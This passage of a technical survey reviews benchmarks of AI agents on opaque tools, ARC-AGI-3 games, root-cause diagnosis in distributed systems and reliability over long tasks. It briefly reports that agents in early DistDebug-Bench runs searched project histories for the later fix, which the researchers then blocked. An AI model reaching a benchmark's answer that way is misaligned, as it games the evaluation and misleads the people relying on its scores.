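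Experiments can also put a system into states it has not been in before. A month of normal records won't show whether the shop would keep working if it lost its cache. Huang and colleagues found the threshold between a nine-second slowdown and a ten-second one only because they slowed the database on purpose. Such an experiment can cause the failure it is meant to reveal if it is run on a live system, so benchmarks of this ability use simulated systems.

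### Tools without instructions

The smallest system an agent can experiment on is a single tool with no description. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such tools in three settings. The first uses simple tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, with the tools' names replaced by meaningless ones. In the second, the agent plays chess but cannot choose its own moves, so each turn it picks one of several unlabelled chess programs to move for it. The third gives the agent unlabelled search tools, each covering a different part of a document collection.

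Their method for learning the tools is a loop. The agent attempts some practice tasks, a second model reads the record and rewrites the tools' descriptions, and the agent tries again with the new descriptions. In the chess and search settings, the second model could also see how the practice tasks turned out.

The loop worked well on the simple tasks. Agents given descriptions of the tools but no information about their inputs solved none of the tasks, because they kept calling the tools without inputs. After the rewriting, they solved 86%, compared with 95% with the full original documentation. GPT-5 reached 80% with neither names nor descriptions.

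Chess was harder. With four programs that each specialised in one stage of the game, GPT-5 picked the best one 23.5% of the time without descriptions, about what chance would give. Practice raised this to 40.1%, and correct descriptions raised it to 64.4%. When the programs differed only in strength, practice raised it only from 24.9% to 29.1%, while with correct descriptions GPT-5 picked the best one every time. Practice may have helped so little partly because the middle program is often good enough to win, so a win is weak evidence of which program is strongest. In the search setting, practice raised accuracy from 18.1% to 21.9%, close to the 22.5% GPT-5 achieved with correct descriptions. When the agent also had a tool that searched the whole collection, practice barely helped.

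These agents learned quickly when the result of one call showed what a tool did, but slowly when the effect appeared many moves later and depended on everything done in between, as effects often do in interacting systems.

Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *ScrambleToolBench*, also changed the tools while the agent was using them. They built a simulated computer with 28 tools for jobs such as listing files and testing network connections, gave each tool a random name, and disguised its inputs and outputs. The agent then faced five tasks in a row, such as finding a corrupted log file, with up to 100 actions for each. To complete an episode it had to solve all five. The researchers could add three complications:

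- between tasks, seven of the 28 names moved to different tools;
- 15% of valid calls failed at random with a timeout message;
- some tasks had a limit of ten steps once the agent had started a certain process.

They ran 15 models through 20 episodes in each condition. These are the shares of episodes completed:

| | Normal names | Random names | Random names that move | All complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
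| Average of 15 models | 93% | 32% | 23% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 90% | 25% |

Most models relied heavily on the tools' names. The strongest models could learn what the tools did by trying them, though this took about three to five times as many actions. They could also usually handle one complication at a time. Even with all the complications at once, Claude Sonnet 5 solved nearly three of the five tasks on average, but never all five.

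When a call fails, an agent has to decide whether the failure was random or a sign that the tool has changed. In the test with random timeouts, the right response was to repeat the call immediately. Claude Sonnet 5 did this for 72% of the failed calls, and GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model, never did. The opposite mistake is to persist with a tool that has changed. In one episode, the small model Qwen 3.6 27B had been using one tool name to search for files. That name then moved to another tool, and calls using it began to return empty results. The model kept using the name for several steps with slightly different search patterns, reasoning that the file might have a number at the end of its name.

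An agent could find a tool that had moved in few calls by using its old notes. Suppose the notes list name A as the tool that reads files and name B as the one that tests connections. The agent calls A, and A now tests connections. The connection tester must have moved from B to A, so another tool now has the name B. The agent should call B next, see which tool it is, look up that tool's old name in the notes, call that name, and continue until it finds the file reader. Because the seven names move in a single closed cycle, this takes at most six extra calls, compared with about 14 for a random search.

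Each task needed four tools, and the chance that at least one of their names had moved was about 71%. The most efficient method would therefore add an average of 0.71 × 6, or about 4.25, actions per task. In the later tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 24 actions beyond the five needed, and Claude Sonnet 5 used about 32. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the 4.25 figure assumes complete notes and both models had tried only about 21 or 22 of the 28 tools before the first change. Even when no names moved, though, they used about 5 and 11 extra actions, respectively.

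Toh and colleagues therefore separately examined the moments when a model had just discovered a changed name and could work out the next step from what it had already learned. Gemini 3.1 Pro called the right name within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for random choice. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 14.1% of the time, compared with 10.6% for random choice. Giving Gemini a permanent table of its findings raised its rate only to 12.8%. With more reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5 completed more episodes because it repeated fewer searches, but it followed the notes at the same rate.

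Real software updates seldom move names around in a closed cycle, so the method by itself has little practical use. The result matters because the agents searched even though they had the information. None of the 15 models belongs to the GPT-6 or Claude Fable families, so it is unclear whether the leading models still do this.

### Games without instructions

In these benchmarks the agent knows its goal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small games in which the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes the ability to select a cell. The games contain no words or numbers. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers kept 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones.

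Scores depend on how many actions the player needs. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (actions a typical successful person used ÷ actions the model used)²

with a small bonus for beating the person. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so completing the first three of five levels at human speed gives 40% for the game. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all of the games. That means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level, so an average person would score below 100%.

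When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% in July, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November. Over the same months, the harness became as important as the model. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the model's own notes, while the adapted one also preserves its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores on the standard harness for two models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize for GPT-6.2 Astra's score, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports Claude Fable 5.2's.

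| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |

(ARC Prize's results page doesn't name the harness behind the 97.7%, but the score is too high to come from the standard one.)

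The model is the same in both columns, so the gap comes from what the harness lets it keep. The Decoder reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. The model then has to reconstruct its theory of the game from its notes before every move. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and its scores fit this explanation. Effort hardly changed the scores in the adapted harness, which ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, but in the standard harness they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Even with reasoning turned off, the adapted harness raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%, which suggests that keeping the history of play accounts for much of the gain.

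The harness also affects which model scores best. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about nine points on the standard harness but trails it by about two on the adapted one. A claim that one of them is better at working out unfamiliar systems is therefore incomplete without the harness used.

A harness can also raise a score by supplying the strategy. Before the launch, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such scores partly measure the people who designed the harness. The adapted harness's features are general and contain no advice about the games, so the 100% is much better evidence of what the model can discover for itself.

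GPT-6 Astra also needed little experimentation. In the adapted harness, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize also tried it in a harness where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and for the guards' patrols. To test its theory of the game, it wrote another program that compared its predictions with what the game did next.

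This ability is separate from finding rules in examples someone else has chosen. In ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, a model sees a few solved puzzles and has to solve another. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of that difference may again be due to the harness, but a model that can infer a rule from well-chosen examples may still be unable to choose the actions that would reveal it.

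Training could have inflated the top scores. ARC Prize believes this happened with its earlier tests. Gemini 3, for instance, used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. Most of the new games are private, which makes them difficult to memorise, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games of its own. The scores are therefore stronger evidence of how well models handle small, unfamiliar games than of how well they handle unfamiliar systems in general.

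The games also lack the time pressure that made the server queue difficult. Their rules are fixed and nothing changes until the player acts, so there is no limit on how long a model can think. A queue that grows by 30 requests a second will grow by 1,800 while an agent spends a minute deciding what to try.

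## Finding the cause of a failure that has spread

To diagnose a failure, an engineer has to work back from its effects to the original fault. This is often harder than predicting the effects of a known fault, because different faults can produce the same symptoms and, as in the inventory case, the errors may appear in a different program from the one that contains the fault.

### From symptom to cause

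*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes one diagnosis that an agent made using the records of a telecoms system. At the start, the agent had only the information that one failure had occurred between 04:00 and 04:30.

The system's overall performance worsened at 04:19, which showed when the failure took hold but not where. Software that scans the records for unusual values then found six candidate causes: two databases with bursts of connections, two slow programs, and two machines with busy processors.

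The agent then ruled out the database bursts, which were brief and came at about 04:02, too early to explain a failure at 04:19. One of the slow programs, labelled docker_006, had the longest delays, and its processor use rose at 04:19 and stayed high. The machine it ran on was busy too, so the fault could have been in either. But a second program on the same machine was running normally, and a fault in the machine would have slowed both. The agent also checked the database that docker_006 depended on and ruled it out. It correctly identified a processor fault in docker_006 as the cause.

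Measurements show when a part began to behave abnormally, logs record the errors that programs detected, and the code can show why those errors occur. On a live system, an engineer would then confirm the diagnosis by making a change, such as moving work away from docker_006 and checking that the delays stop. An agent working from old records can't do this, so it has to rule out other possible causes.

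Elimination works when the evidence is more likely under one explanation than under another. For two candidate causes A and B,

odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of it if B is true)

Suppose an engineer considers a program fault and a machine fault equally likely. Either would make the program slow, so the slowness leaves the odds at 1 to 1. If another program on the same machine would run normally in 90% of program faults but only 5% of machine faults, finding that it runs normally moves the odds to 18 to 1 in favour of a program fault. Ten more signs of slowness would barely change the odds. An agent can therefore collect a lot of evidence that fits its theory without testing it.

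### Why a patch is a weaker test

Most benchmarks for coding agents require a patch, a change to the code that makes a set of tests pass. A patch can hide a symptom without fixing its cause, for instance by discarding a corrupted value without stopping the corruption. The fix may also be only a few lines long, even when finding where it belongs requires understanding how several programs interact.

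In *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two abilities in a small trial. They asked a repair agent to fix ten bugs without giving it a diagnosis. For each bug, GPT-5.4 had produced at least one diagnosis that missed all of the faulty code. The agent produced a patch in 93% of attempts but changed the faulty code in only 7%. The trial didn't record whether the patches solved the problem, so some that changed other code may still have worked.

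Six bugs had both a good and a bad diagnosis from the same model. The repair agent changed the faulty code in 9 of 18 attempts with the good diagnosis, 2 of 18 with no diagnosis, and none with the bad one. The good diagnosis also cut the average cost of an attempt from $2.02 to $1.34. Six bugs are too few for precise estimates, but the difference between good and bad diagnoses is large.

### Faults in the code of real systems

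DistDebug-Bench, published in November 2026, is the most detailed test of this ability. It contains 120 real failures from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run on many machines and work as one. These systems include widely used software for storing data, passing messages and managing clusters.

For each failure, the agent receives the original bug report, any logs or files that came with it, and the code as it stood before the fix. It has to identify the blocks of code that caused the failure. Three people independently studied each fix, marked the smallest blocks of code that contained the fault, and then resolved their disagreements. The 219 marked blocks have a median length of four lines, in systems that can contain millions of lines. In 55 of the failures the cause involves more than one block, and in 29 it involves more than one file.

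The reports rarely identify the cause directly. In 82 of the 120, the text doesn't name the function at fault, and 75 have no usable stack trace (the list of functions that were running when a program failed).

The main score is coverage, and precision shows how much irrelevant code the agent named:

coverage = causal blocks the agent found ÷ all causal blocks

precision = causal blocks among those it named ÷ all blocks it named

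If two blocks caused a failure and the agent names three blocks, one of them correctly, its coverage is 50% and its precision is 33%. Jiang and colleagues averaged the results of three attempts at each failure.

All the bugs are public, so an agent might find or remember the answer. In early runs, agents searched the projects' histories for the later fix. The team then deleted everything dated after the failure, disguised the folder names, and discarded any attempt in which the bug's hidden identification number appeared. For GPT-5.4, suspicious attempts fell from 102 of 360 to 4.

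It is harder to rule out that models remember the bugs from training. On 66 bugs whose reports didn't give away the file or function, GPT-5.4 named 21% of the causal functions from the report alone and 47% when it could also read the code. Adding the bug's identification number to the report didn't help. Coverage was also no higher for older bugs, which were more likely to appear in training data. Memory probably contributes little to the scores, though these tests can't exclude it.

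Jiang and colleagues ran 13 models in the same minimal harness. These are six of them:

| Model | Causal files found | Causal blocks found | Precision | Failures with unstable diagnoses | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% | 72.6% | 46.0% | 12% | 130,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% | 71.8% | 49.0% | 16% | 149,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 19% | 474,000 |
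| Kimi K2.6 | 79.2% | 62.0% | 49.2% | 28% | 2,784,000 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76.7% | 59.5% | 45.5% | 16% | 665,000 |
| o4-mini | 64.2% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 28% | 498,000 |

The best models usually find the right file but often miss some of the relevant code in it. They also name too many blocks of code. GPT-6 Astra named 3.3 per diagnosis, while the average failure involves 1.8, so an engineer following its diagnoses would spend much of the time reading irrelevant code. Its coverage has a margin of error of about seven points, so the order of the top three models is uncertain. But GPT-6 Astra clearly improved on GPT-5.2-Codex, and it used a fifth of the tokens.

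The scoring is slightly too strict, because a correct diagnosis can locate the fault in a different place from the one the annotators chose. Two AI reviewers checked a sample of the missed blocks. Average coverage would rise by 2.3 points if the scoring also counted the cases where both reviewers judged the agent correct, and by 7.2 points if it relied on the more lenient reviewer alone.

Among failures without a stack trace, GPT-6 Astra's coverage was much higher when the bug report named a faulty function (94.8%) than when it named none of the causal code (65.6%). The first figure comes from only 16 failures, whose reports already gave part of the answer. The second comes from 42 failures and better reflects the model's ability to work from symptoms. The failures with vaguer reports may also be harder in other ways, so the missing names may not explain the whole gap.

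A misleading stack trace may be worse than no trace. When the report named no causal code, GPT-5.2-Codex covered 44.9% of the causal blocks without a trace, but only 14.3% with a trace that began in a different component from the fault. Only seven failures had such misleading traces, but 12 of the 17 combinations of model and harness tested scored below 40% on them.

### Early commitment to a wrong explanation

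One failure shows how a diagnosis goes wrong. ZooKeeper is a program that other systems use to keep small pieces of shared data consistent. It runs on several servers, and a majority of them, called a quorum, has to agree on each change. In a bug known as ZooKeeper-2845, the servers ended up with different data:

1. Server C, the leader, wrote a change to its log on disk. Servers A and B restarted before they received it.
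2. A and B formed a new quorum without the change.
3. C had kept its old database in memory to save time. That copy didn't include the change, so C seemed to match the others, and the change stayed in its log.
4. C later restarted, read the log and applied the change. It now held an item that A and B lacked.

The bug report mostly discusses quorums and the election of a leader, and the code for both is in a folder called "quorum". Many agents went straight to that folder and searched only there. But the main fault is in the folder above, in a function that shuts a server down and leaves the old database in memory. Agents that stayed in the quorum folder could build a coherent story about how servers synchronise, and they had no reason to doubt it, because the code they were reading was involved in the failure. (One version of the labels printed in the paper also marks a second block, inside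 the quorum folder, so these agents were looking in a partly relevant place.)

GPT-5.3-Codex diagnosed this bug inconsistently. Two of its attempts began with similar searches about keeping the database. One continued into the synchronisation code and wrongly blamed that. The other also searched for "clear" and "shutdown", in effect looking for how the old data could still be there, then opened the right function and found the fault.

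Jiang and colleagues call this early commitment "tunnel vision", and tried to measure how often agents escape from it. They counted a run as a late recovery if the agent's final diagnosis included neither of the first two source files it had opened. This happened in 26 of 124 runs (21%), but in only 9 of the 80 successful runs (11%).

These figures should be read with care, because an agent that opens the right file first has no early mistake to recover from. The 44 failed runs are more informative. In 27 of them, the agent ended by blaming at least one of the first two files it had opened, which is consistent with committing to an explanation early. In the other 17, the agent moved on to other files and was still wrong. Most of the 124 runs used a harness in which the team did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the rates may not apply to the leading models.

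Small differences at the start of a run can also change the answer. In another ZooKeeper failure, successful and failed runs all opened the right log early. The successful runs searched it for exceptions, the messages that programs write when an operation fails, and found the relevant one. The failed runs searched for messages about elections or read particular lines, and found other, temporary errors.

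Jiang and colleagues call a diagnosis unstable when coverage differs by more than 20 points between attempts at the same failure. GPT-6 Astra's diagnoses were unstable for 14 of the 120 failures, and GPT-5.5's for 23. For GPT-5.5, the share rose to 29% when the report had no stack trace and named no causal code. Luck explains only a small part of what GPT-6 Astra, the best model, misses. Picking its best attempt out of three every time would raise its coverage from 72.6% to 76.5%, which still leaves out almost a quarter of the causal code.

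### Faults in running systems

Engineers who keep online services running usually have to find the faulty part before anyone looks at its code. They work from telemetry, which consists of measurements, logs, and traces. Traces record which program called which and how long each call took. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) divides the benchmarks for this work into those that supply a fixed set of telemetry, those that replay a recorded incident, and those that let an agent examine and change a live cluster.

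OpenRCA, from 2025, belongs to the first group. It has 335 cases from three systems, called Bank, Telecom and Market. For each case, the agent gets half an hour of telemetry and a question about when a failure began, which component caused it, why, or a combination of these. The answer counts only if every part is right. In the original study, the best model solved 11.3% of the cases, using an agent that wrote programs to analyse the data.

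Newer models did little better with the same agent. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 2026, solved 13.1%. One reason may be how the agent searches. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that the agent often leaves some files unread and tends to choose the first anomaly it detects as the cause. When a failure has spread, that anomaly is often an effect rather than the cause.

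Diagnosing a failure also involves querying the system and seeing how it responds, which an agent can't do with a fixed file of telemetry. ITBench (2025) and SREGym (2026) give the agent a live cluster with a deliberately introduced fault. *SREGym* argues that earlier live benchmarks were too simple to resemble real failures, because they couldn't coordinate events across machines, simulate low-level faults or add realistic noise. SREGym tests whether an agent can limit the damage as well as find the cause.

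In live tests, though, the same injected fault can be mild in one run and severe in the next, depending on how busy the cluster is, so two agents may face different problems. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, tried to combine the strengths of both methods. They caused each fault on a real cluster, checked that it had the intended effect, and ran every diagnostic query an agent was likely to need. They stored the replies, an average of 599 per case for a demonstration shop and 1,708 for a larger railway booking system. An agent can choose its own queries, and every agent gets the same reply to the same query, but an agent can't test a theory by changing the system.

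The benchmark has 754 cases and 57 types of fault. To succeed, an agent has to name both the faulty component and the type of fault. Of the 11 models tested, GLM-5.1 scored highest on the shop (78%) and GPT-5 on the railway system (68%). None of the 11 is among the current leaders, so the scores don't show how good agents are now.

An average like this can also hide a complete failure on one type of problem. On the railway system, GPT-5 solved 88% of the cases rated easy and 89% of those rated medium, but none of those rated hard. The hard cases were slowdowns in which every program appeared healthy and the delay had spread across many services. The best of the 11 models solved 29% of the hard cases.

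### Right answers without the evidence

Cloud-OpsBench also checks whether an agent gathered the facts that support its answer. In one case, the shop's currency service had stopped receiving requests. The cluster decides where to send requests by matching labels, and here it was looking for a program with two labels when the running program had only one. Wang, Yu and colleagues wrote down what an agent has to observe to establish this:

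complete evidence = no destination found AND (full configuration read OR (required labels read AND actual labels read))

An agent can therefore take either of two routes. But if it learns only that there is no destination and which labels the cluster requires, it hasn't confirmed the mismatch, even if it guesses correctly.

GPT-5 gave the right answer without complete evidence in 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the railway cases. It was right in 68% of cases on each system, so nearly half of its correct diagnoses on the shop lacked complete evidence. To check whether the rule for judging evidence was too strict, Wang, Yu and colleagues examined 100 such runs from three models. In 73, the agent stopped at an error message that suggested the answer and never looked at the setting or component that caused the error. In another 22, its evidence fitted more than one cause. In the remaining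 5, the agent established the cause in a valid way that the rule didn't recognize.

Two of the runs show what this means in practice:

- An agent correctly reported that a login service was using the wrong port to reach its database. It had confirmed that port 34001 didn't answer, but never looked up the port that the database did use, which was 3306.
- An agent correctly reported a deliberate delay in the code of the product catalogue, after seeing response times rise from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. It never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait for three seconds.

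The agents may have been able to guess because they had a list of the allowed components and fault types. On a real system nobody supplies such a list, and a guess is harder to act on. An engineer repairing the login service needs to know the correct port, not only that the current one is wrong.

Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, made the opposite error in 21.7% of the shop cases, gathering complete evidence but still giving the wrong answer. Failing to collect evidence and misjudging it need different remedies.

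### A catalogue of reasoning errors

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, tried to isolate errors of judgement. They gave six open-weight models a prepared list of alerts and access to a map of how the system's parts were connected, so the models didn't have to search through raw telemetry. From the records of these runs they drew up a list of 16 reasoning errors:

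| Kind of error | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Managing the investigation | Keeps a claim after contrary evidence; treats an imagined tool result as real; speculates at length; repeats itself without progress; miscalculates |
| Understanding the system | Misreads a measurement; blames the part that reported the symptom; blames one copy of a program without evidence that singles it out; selects evidence arbitrarily |
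| General reasoning | Invents evidence; puts events in the wrong order; claims a causal link that nothing supports; relies on weak evidence; settles on one theory too early; draws an invalid inference; contradicts itself |

GPT-5 then labelled these errors in 3,073 runs. Four errors were most strongly associated with wrong answers: settling on one theory too early, repeating steps without progress, selecting evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a claim after contrary evidence. When a run contained one of these four, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. This doesn't prove that the errors caused the wrong answers, because a hard case could produce both.

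The models were older and mostly weak. The best one included the right component and fault type in its three guesses in 36% of cases on one system and 9% on another. The list is therefore a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does. At least one of the listed failures, early commitment, also appears in the newer models that Jiang and colleagues tested.

When Riddell and colleagues removed the alerts based on traces, accuracy often improved. This was unexpected because traces show how a failure spreads. But there were a great many of these alerts, and the models concentrated on calls between programs and neglected other connections, such as which programs shared a machine.

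### Separating the search for evidence from the judgement

The telecoms diagnosis at the start of this section comes from a system designed to address this problem. Wang, Qin and colleagues argue that ordinary software should find unusual values in telemetry, and that a language model should only judge what they mean.

In EviRCA, a conventional program compares each measurement with its usual values for that day, ignoring brief changes. It also looks for slow or failed calls in the traces and bursts of informative messages in the logs. It then writes a short card for each anomaly, listing the component, when the anomaly began and the possible reasons. If several programs on one machine slow down together, it adds a card for the machine. The model reads the cards, requests more detail through a few fixed tools, and names the cause. The model never sees all the raw data at once and doesn't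 write code to analyse the data.

These are the shares of OpenRCA cases solved with DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| | Bank | Telecom | Market | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, which writes its own analysis | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5% | 13.1% |
| One answer from measurements chosen by engineers | 12.5% | 19.6% | 14.9% | 14.6% |
| EviRCA | 52.2% | 62.7% | 29.7% | 43.9% |

With a second model, Qwen3.7-Plus, EviRCA solved 40.6%, while the best alternative solved 15.2%. EviRCA also used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens than the original agent. In the second row of the table, the model received the measurements that experts considered most useful and still did badly. It also needed information about which values were abnormal and when they had become so.

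Traces were essential here, unlike in the experiment by Riddell and colleagues. Without them, EviRCA's score on Telecom fell by 45 points. A likely explanation for the difference is that EviRCA's software reduces the traces to a few conclusions before the model reads them, though the two studies also used different models and mostly different systems.

Wang, Qin and colleagues also traced the causes of the remaining errors. In cases with a single fault, only 22.5% of the errors arose because the software had failed to find the faulty component. In 35%, the model chose a component that showed a stronger anomaly but was only affected by the fault. In 21% it chose the wrong reason, and in 14% it misread how the failure had spread. So the remedy made evidence much easier to find, and most of the remaining errors were errors of judgement.

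EviRCA is told how many faults occurred and chooses from a fixed list of components and reasons, advantages that an engineer would not always have. Somebody also has to describe each new system to it. Its accuracy is limited by its detectors. In 90% of its failures on network faults in the Market system, the component at fault was missing from the cards, so no model could have identified it from them.

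### Is the limit in the model or the harness?

Many of these failures may occur because the model can't reason well enough about how a fault spreads, which only better models will fix. Another possible explanation is that the harness presents evidence poorly and doesn't require the model to test its theory. If so, existing models could do much better with a better harness.

DistDebug-Bench offers a direct comparison, since Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-Codex in three harnesses:

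| Harness | Causal blocks found | Precision | Blocks named per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 59.5% | 45.5% | 2.3 |
| OpenCode | 51.4% | 49.3% | 1.8 |
| Codex CLI | 49.9% | 52.7% | 1.6 |

The harness changed coverage by up to ten points, mainly by changing how many blocks of code the model named. Agents that named more blocks found more of the causal ones but also included more irrelevant ones. In every harness, coverage fell sharply when the report didn't point to the code. Changing the model had a larger effect. In Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-6 Astra's coverage was 13 points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex's, with about the same precision.

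This slightly favours the first explanation. The comparison included only two models, both older, and all three harnesses are general coding tools. None of them makes an agent keep a list of rival theories or check that its chosen cause explains every symptom, the changes Jiang and colleagues recommend.

*Graph of States* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar harness that keeps a diagram of the possible causes, with the evidence for and against each, and directs the agent to the most likely one. The agent may move on to a more specific cause only when the current one has enough support and is clearly more likely than the others. If new evidence makes another cause more likely, the harness discards the conclusions that depended on the old one and sends the agent back.

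On 150 real incidents at the computer maker Lenovo, this harness found the exact cause in 70.7% of cases. The best of eight alternatives using the same model, GPT-5.1, found it in 34.0%. The gap was much smaller when closely related causes also counted as correct, with 88% for this harness and 78–87% for the alternatives. As on DistDebug-Bench, agents in ordinary harnesses usually reached the right area but failed to identify the exact fault.

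Tracking theories may not account for the whole gain. Luo and colleagues divided the work among specialists in Linux, networks and databases. The other multi-agent systems used specialists in processors, memory and disks, each with access only to data for its own area. A judge model also did the scoring. Even so, the score doubled with the same model, so the model alone probably doesn't set the limit.

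Cloud-OpsBench helps distinguish the two explanations because it scores evidence and answers separately. It tested one model, GLM-5.1, in several harnesses with the same limit of 50 diagnostic queries. On the railway system, switching from a plain loop to the Codex harness raised the share of cases with complete evidence from 38% to 81%, but raised the share with the right answer only from 55% to 67%. In at least 14% of cases, the model in the Codex harness had all the evidence it needed and still gave the wrong answer.

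EviRCA's results follow the same pattern. A better supply of evidence tripled the score, and most of the remaining failures were errors of judgement. Its two models also failed largely on the same cases, which could mean that they share a weakness or that the telemetry isn't enough to identify the cause. The harness therefore seems to explain most of the very low scores on raw telemetry. The model's judgement matters more once it has the evidence, as when GLM-5.1 misread a complete set of facts. None of these studies ran GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 in a harness that tracks rival theories, so it is unknown how much a better harness would help the strongest models.

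## Reliability over long tasks

The agent that traced the shop's errors to its inventory service needed 31 steps. Repairing a system or moving it to new machines can take hundreds. An agent that seldom makes a mistake can still fail most jobs of that length, because every step is another chance for something to go wrong.

### How errors accumulate

A simple estimate of the risk makes three assumptions. Every step has the same chance of success, a failure at one step doesn't affect the chance of failure at another, and any failure ruins the task. Then

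chance of completing the task = p^n

where p is the chance of success at each step and n is the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step task with a probability of 0.98^50, or about 36%.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 74% |

Small gains in the success rate of each step matter a great deal on long tasks. An improvement from 98% to 99.5% would barely show in a test of single tool calls, but it more than doubles the success rate over 50 steps.

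Real agents can do better than this estimate because they can repair some of their errors, such as invalid tool calls. If an agent makes an error at 2% of steps but repairs three quarters of those errors, only 0.5% of steps leave a lasting error. The agent then completes 78% of 50-step tasks, instead of the 36% it would complete without repairs.

An agent needs some sign of an error before it can make a repair. A misspelled tool name produces an error message at once, but an agent that sends a correct command to the wrong server gets no message and may go on for an hour before anything looks odd.

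Errors also cluster, because one early mistake can spoil many later steps. Suppose an agent moving a company's data starts by mistaking an old copy of the database for the live one. Every later command may run properly, but on the wrong data. The mistaken belief stays in the agent's history, so it influences each later decision.

An agent's success rate on whole tasks can't be worked out from its accuracy on single steps, because errors can cluster in a few tasks. For example, two agents could each get 98% of steps right over many 50-step tasks. If the first agent's errors are scattered at random, it completes 36% of its tasks without an error. If the second agent picks the wrong database in 2% of tasks, which makes all 50 steps of those tasks wrong, and makes no other mistakes, it completes 98% of its tasks.

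### One success and repeated success

The same arithmetic applies to pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task k times in a row. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a nightly job each time, its chance of completing it eight nights in a row (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@8 is almost 100%. That figure is useful when someone can check the results and keep a good one, as with a computer-checked proof, but of little use when every attempt charges a customer's card.

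The pass^k metric also shows whether an agent's failures are spread across a benchmark's tasks or confined to a few. An agent that averages 90% success on ten tasks has a pass^8 of 43% if its chance of success is 90% on each task. If it instead always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%, and its owner can give the tenth task to someone else.

Researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs,

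pass^k = (ways to choose k runs from the c successes) ÷ (ways to choose k runs from all n)

If five of six runs succeed, five of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used this formula on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models had no tools, so neither the tools nor the harness could have caused the failures. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. For these five, the chance of getting all four variants right four times each (16 correct answers) averaged 85.8%.

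If the models' errors had been scattered at random, a 97% success rate would have given only a 61% chance of 16 correct answers in a row. But the errors were concentrated in certain families of questions, and 73% of all the models' wrong answers came from questions about pictures. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so the test overstates how often models fail easy questions in general. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent, because although people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, nobody was asked the same question four times.

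### Office work repeated 20 times

An agent that works with tools has more ways to be inconsistent. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of the 507 tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench. The tasks come from five businesses: an online shop, a travel company, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm.

In a typical task, a simulated customer wants a refund for part of an order. The agent has to find the order, check the company's rules, ask for any missing confirmation, and change only that order. The customer reveals some facts only if the agent asks. The rules range from 945 words for the shop to 3,684 for the travel company.

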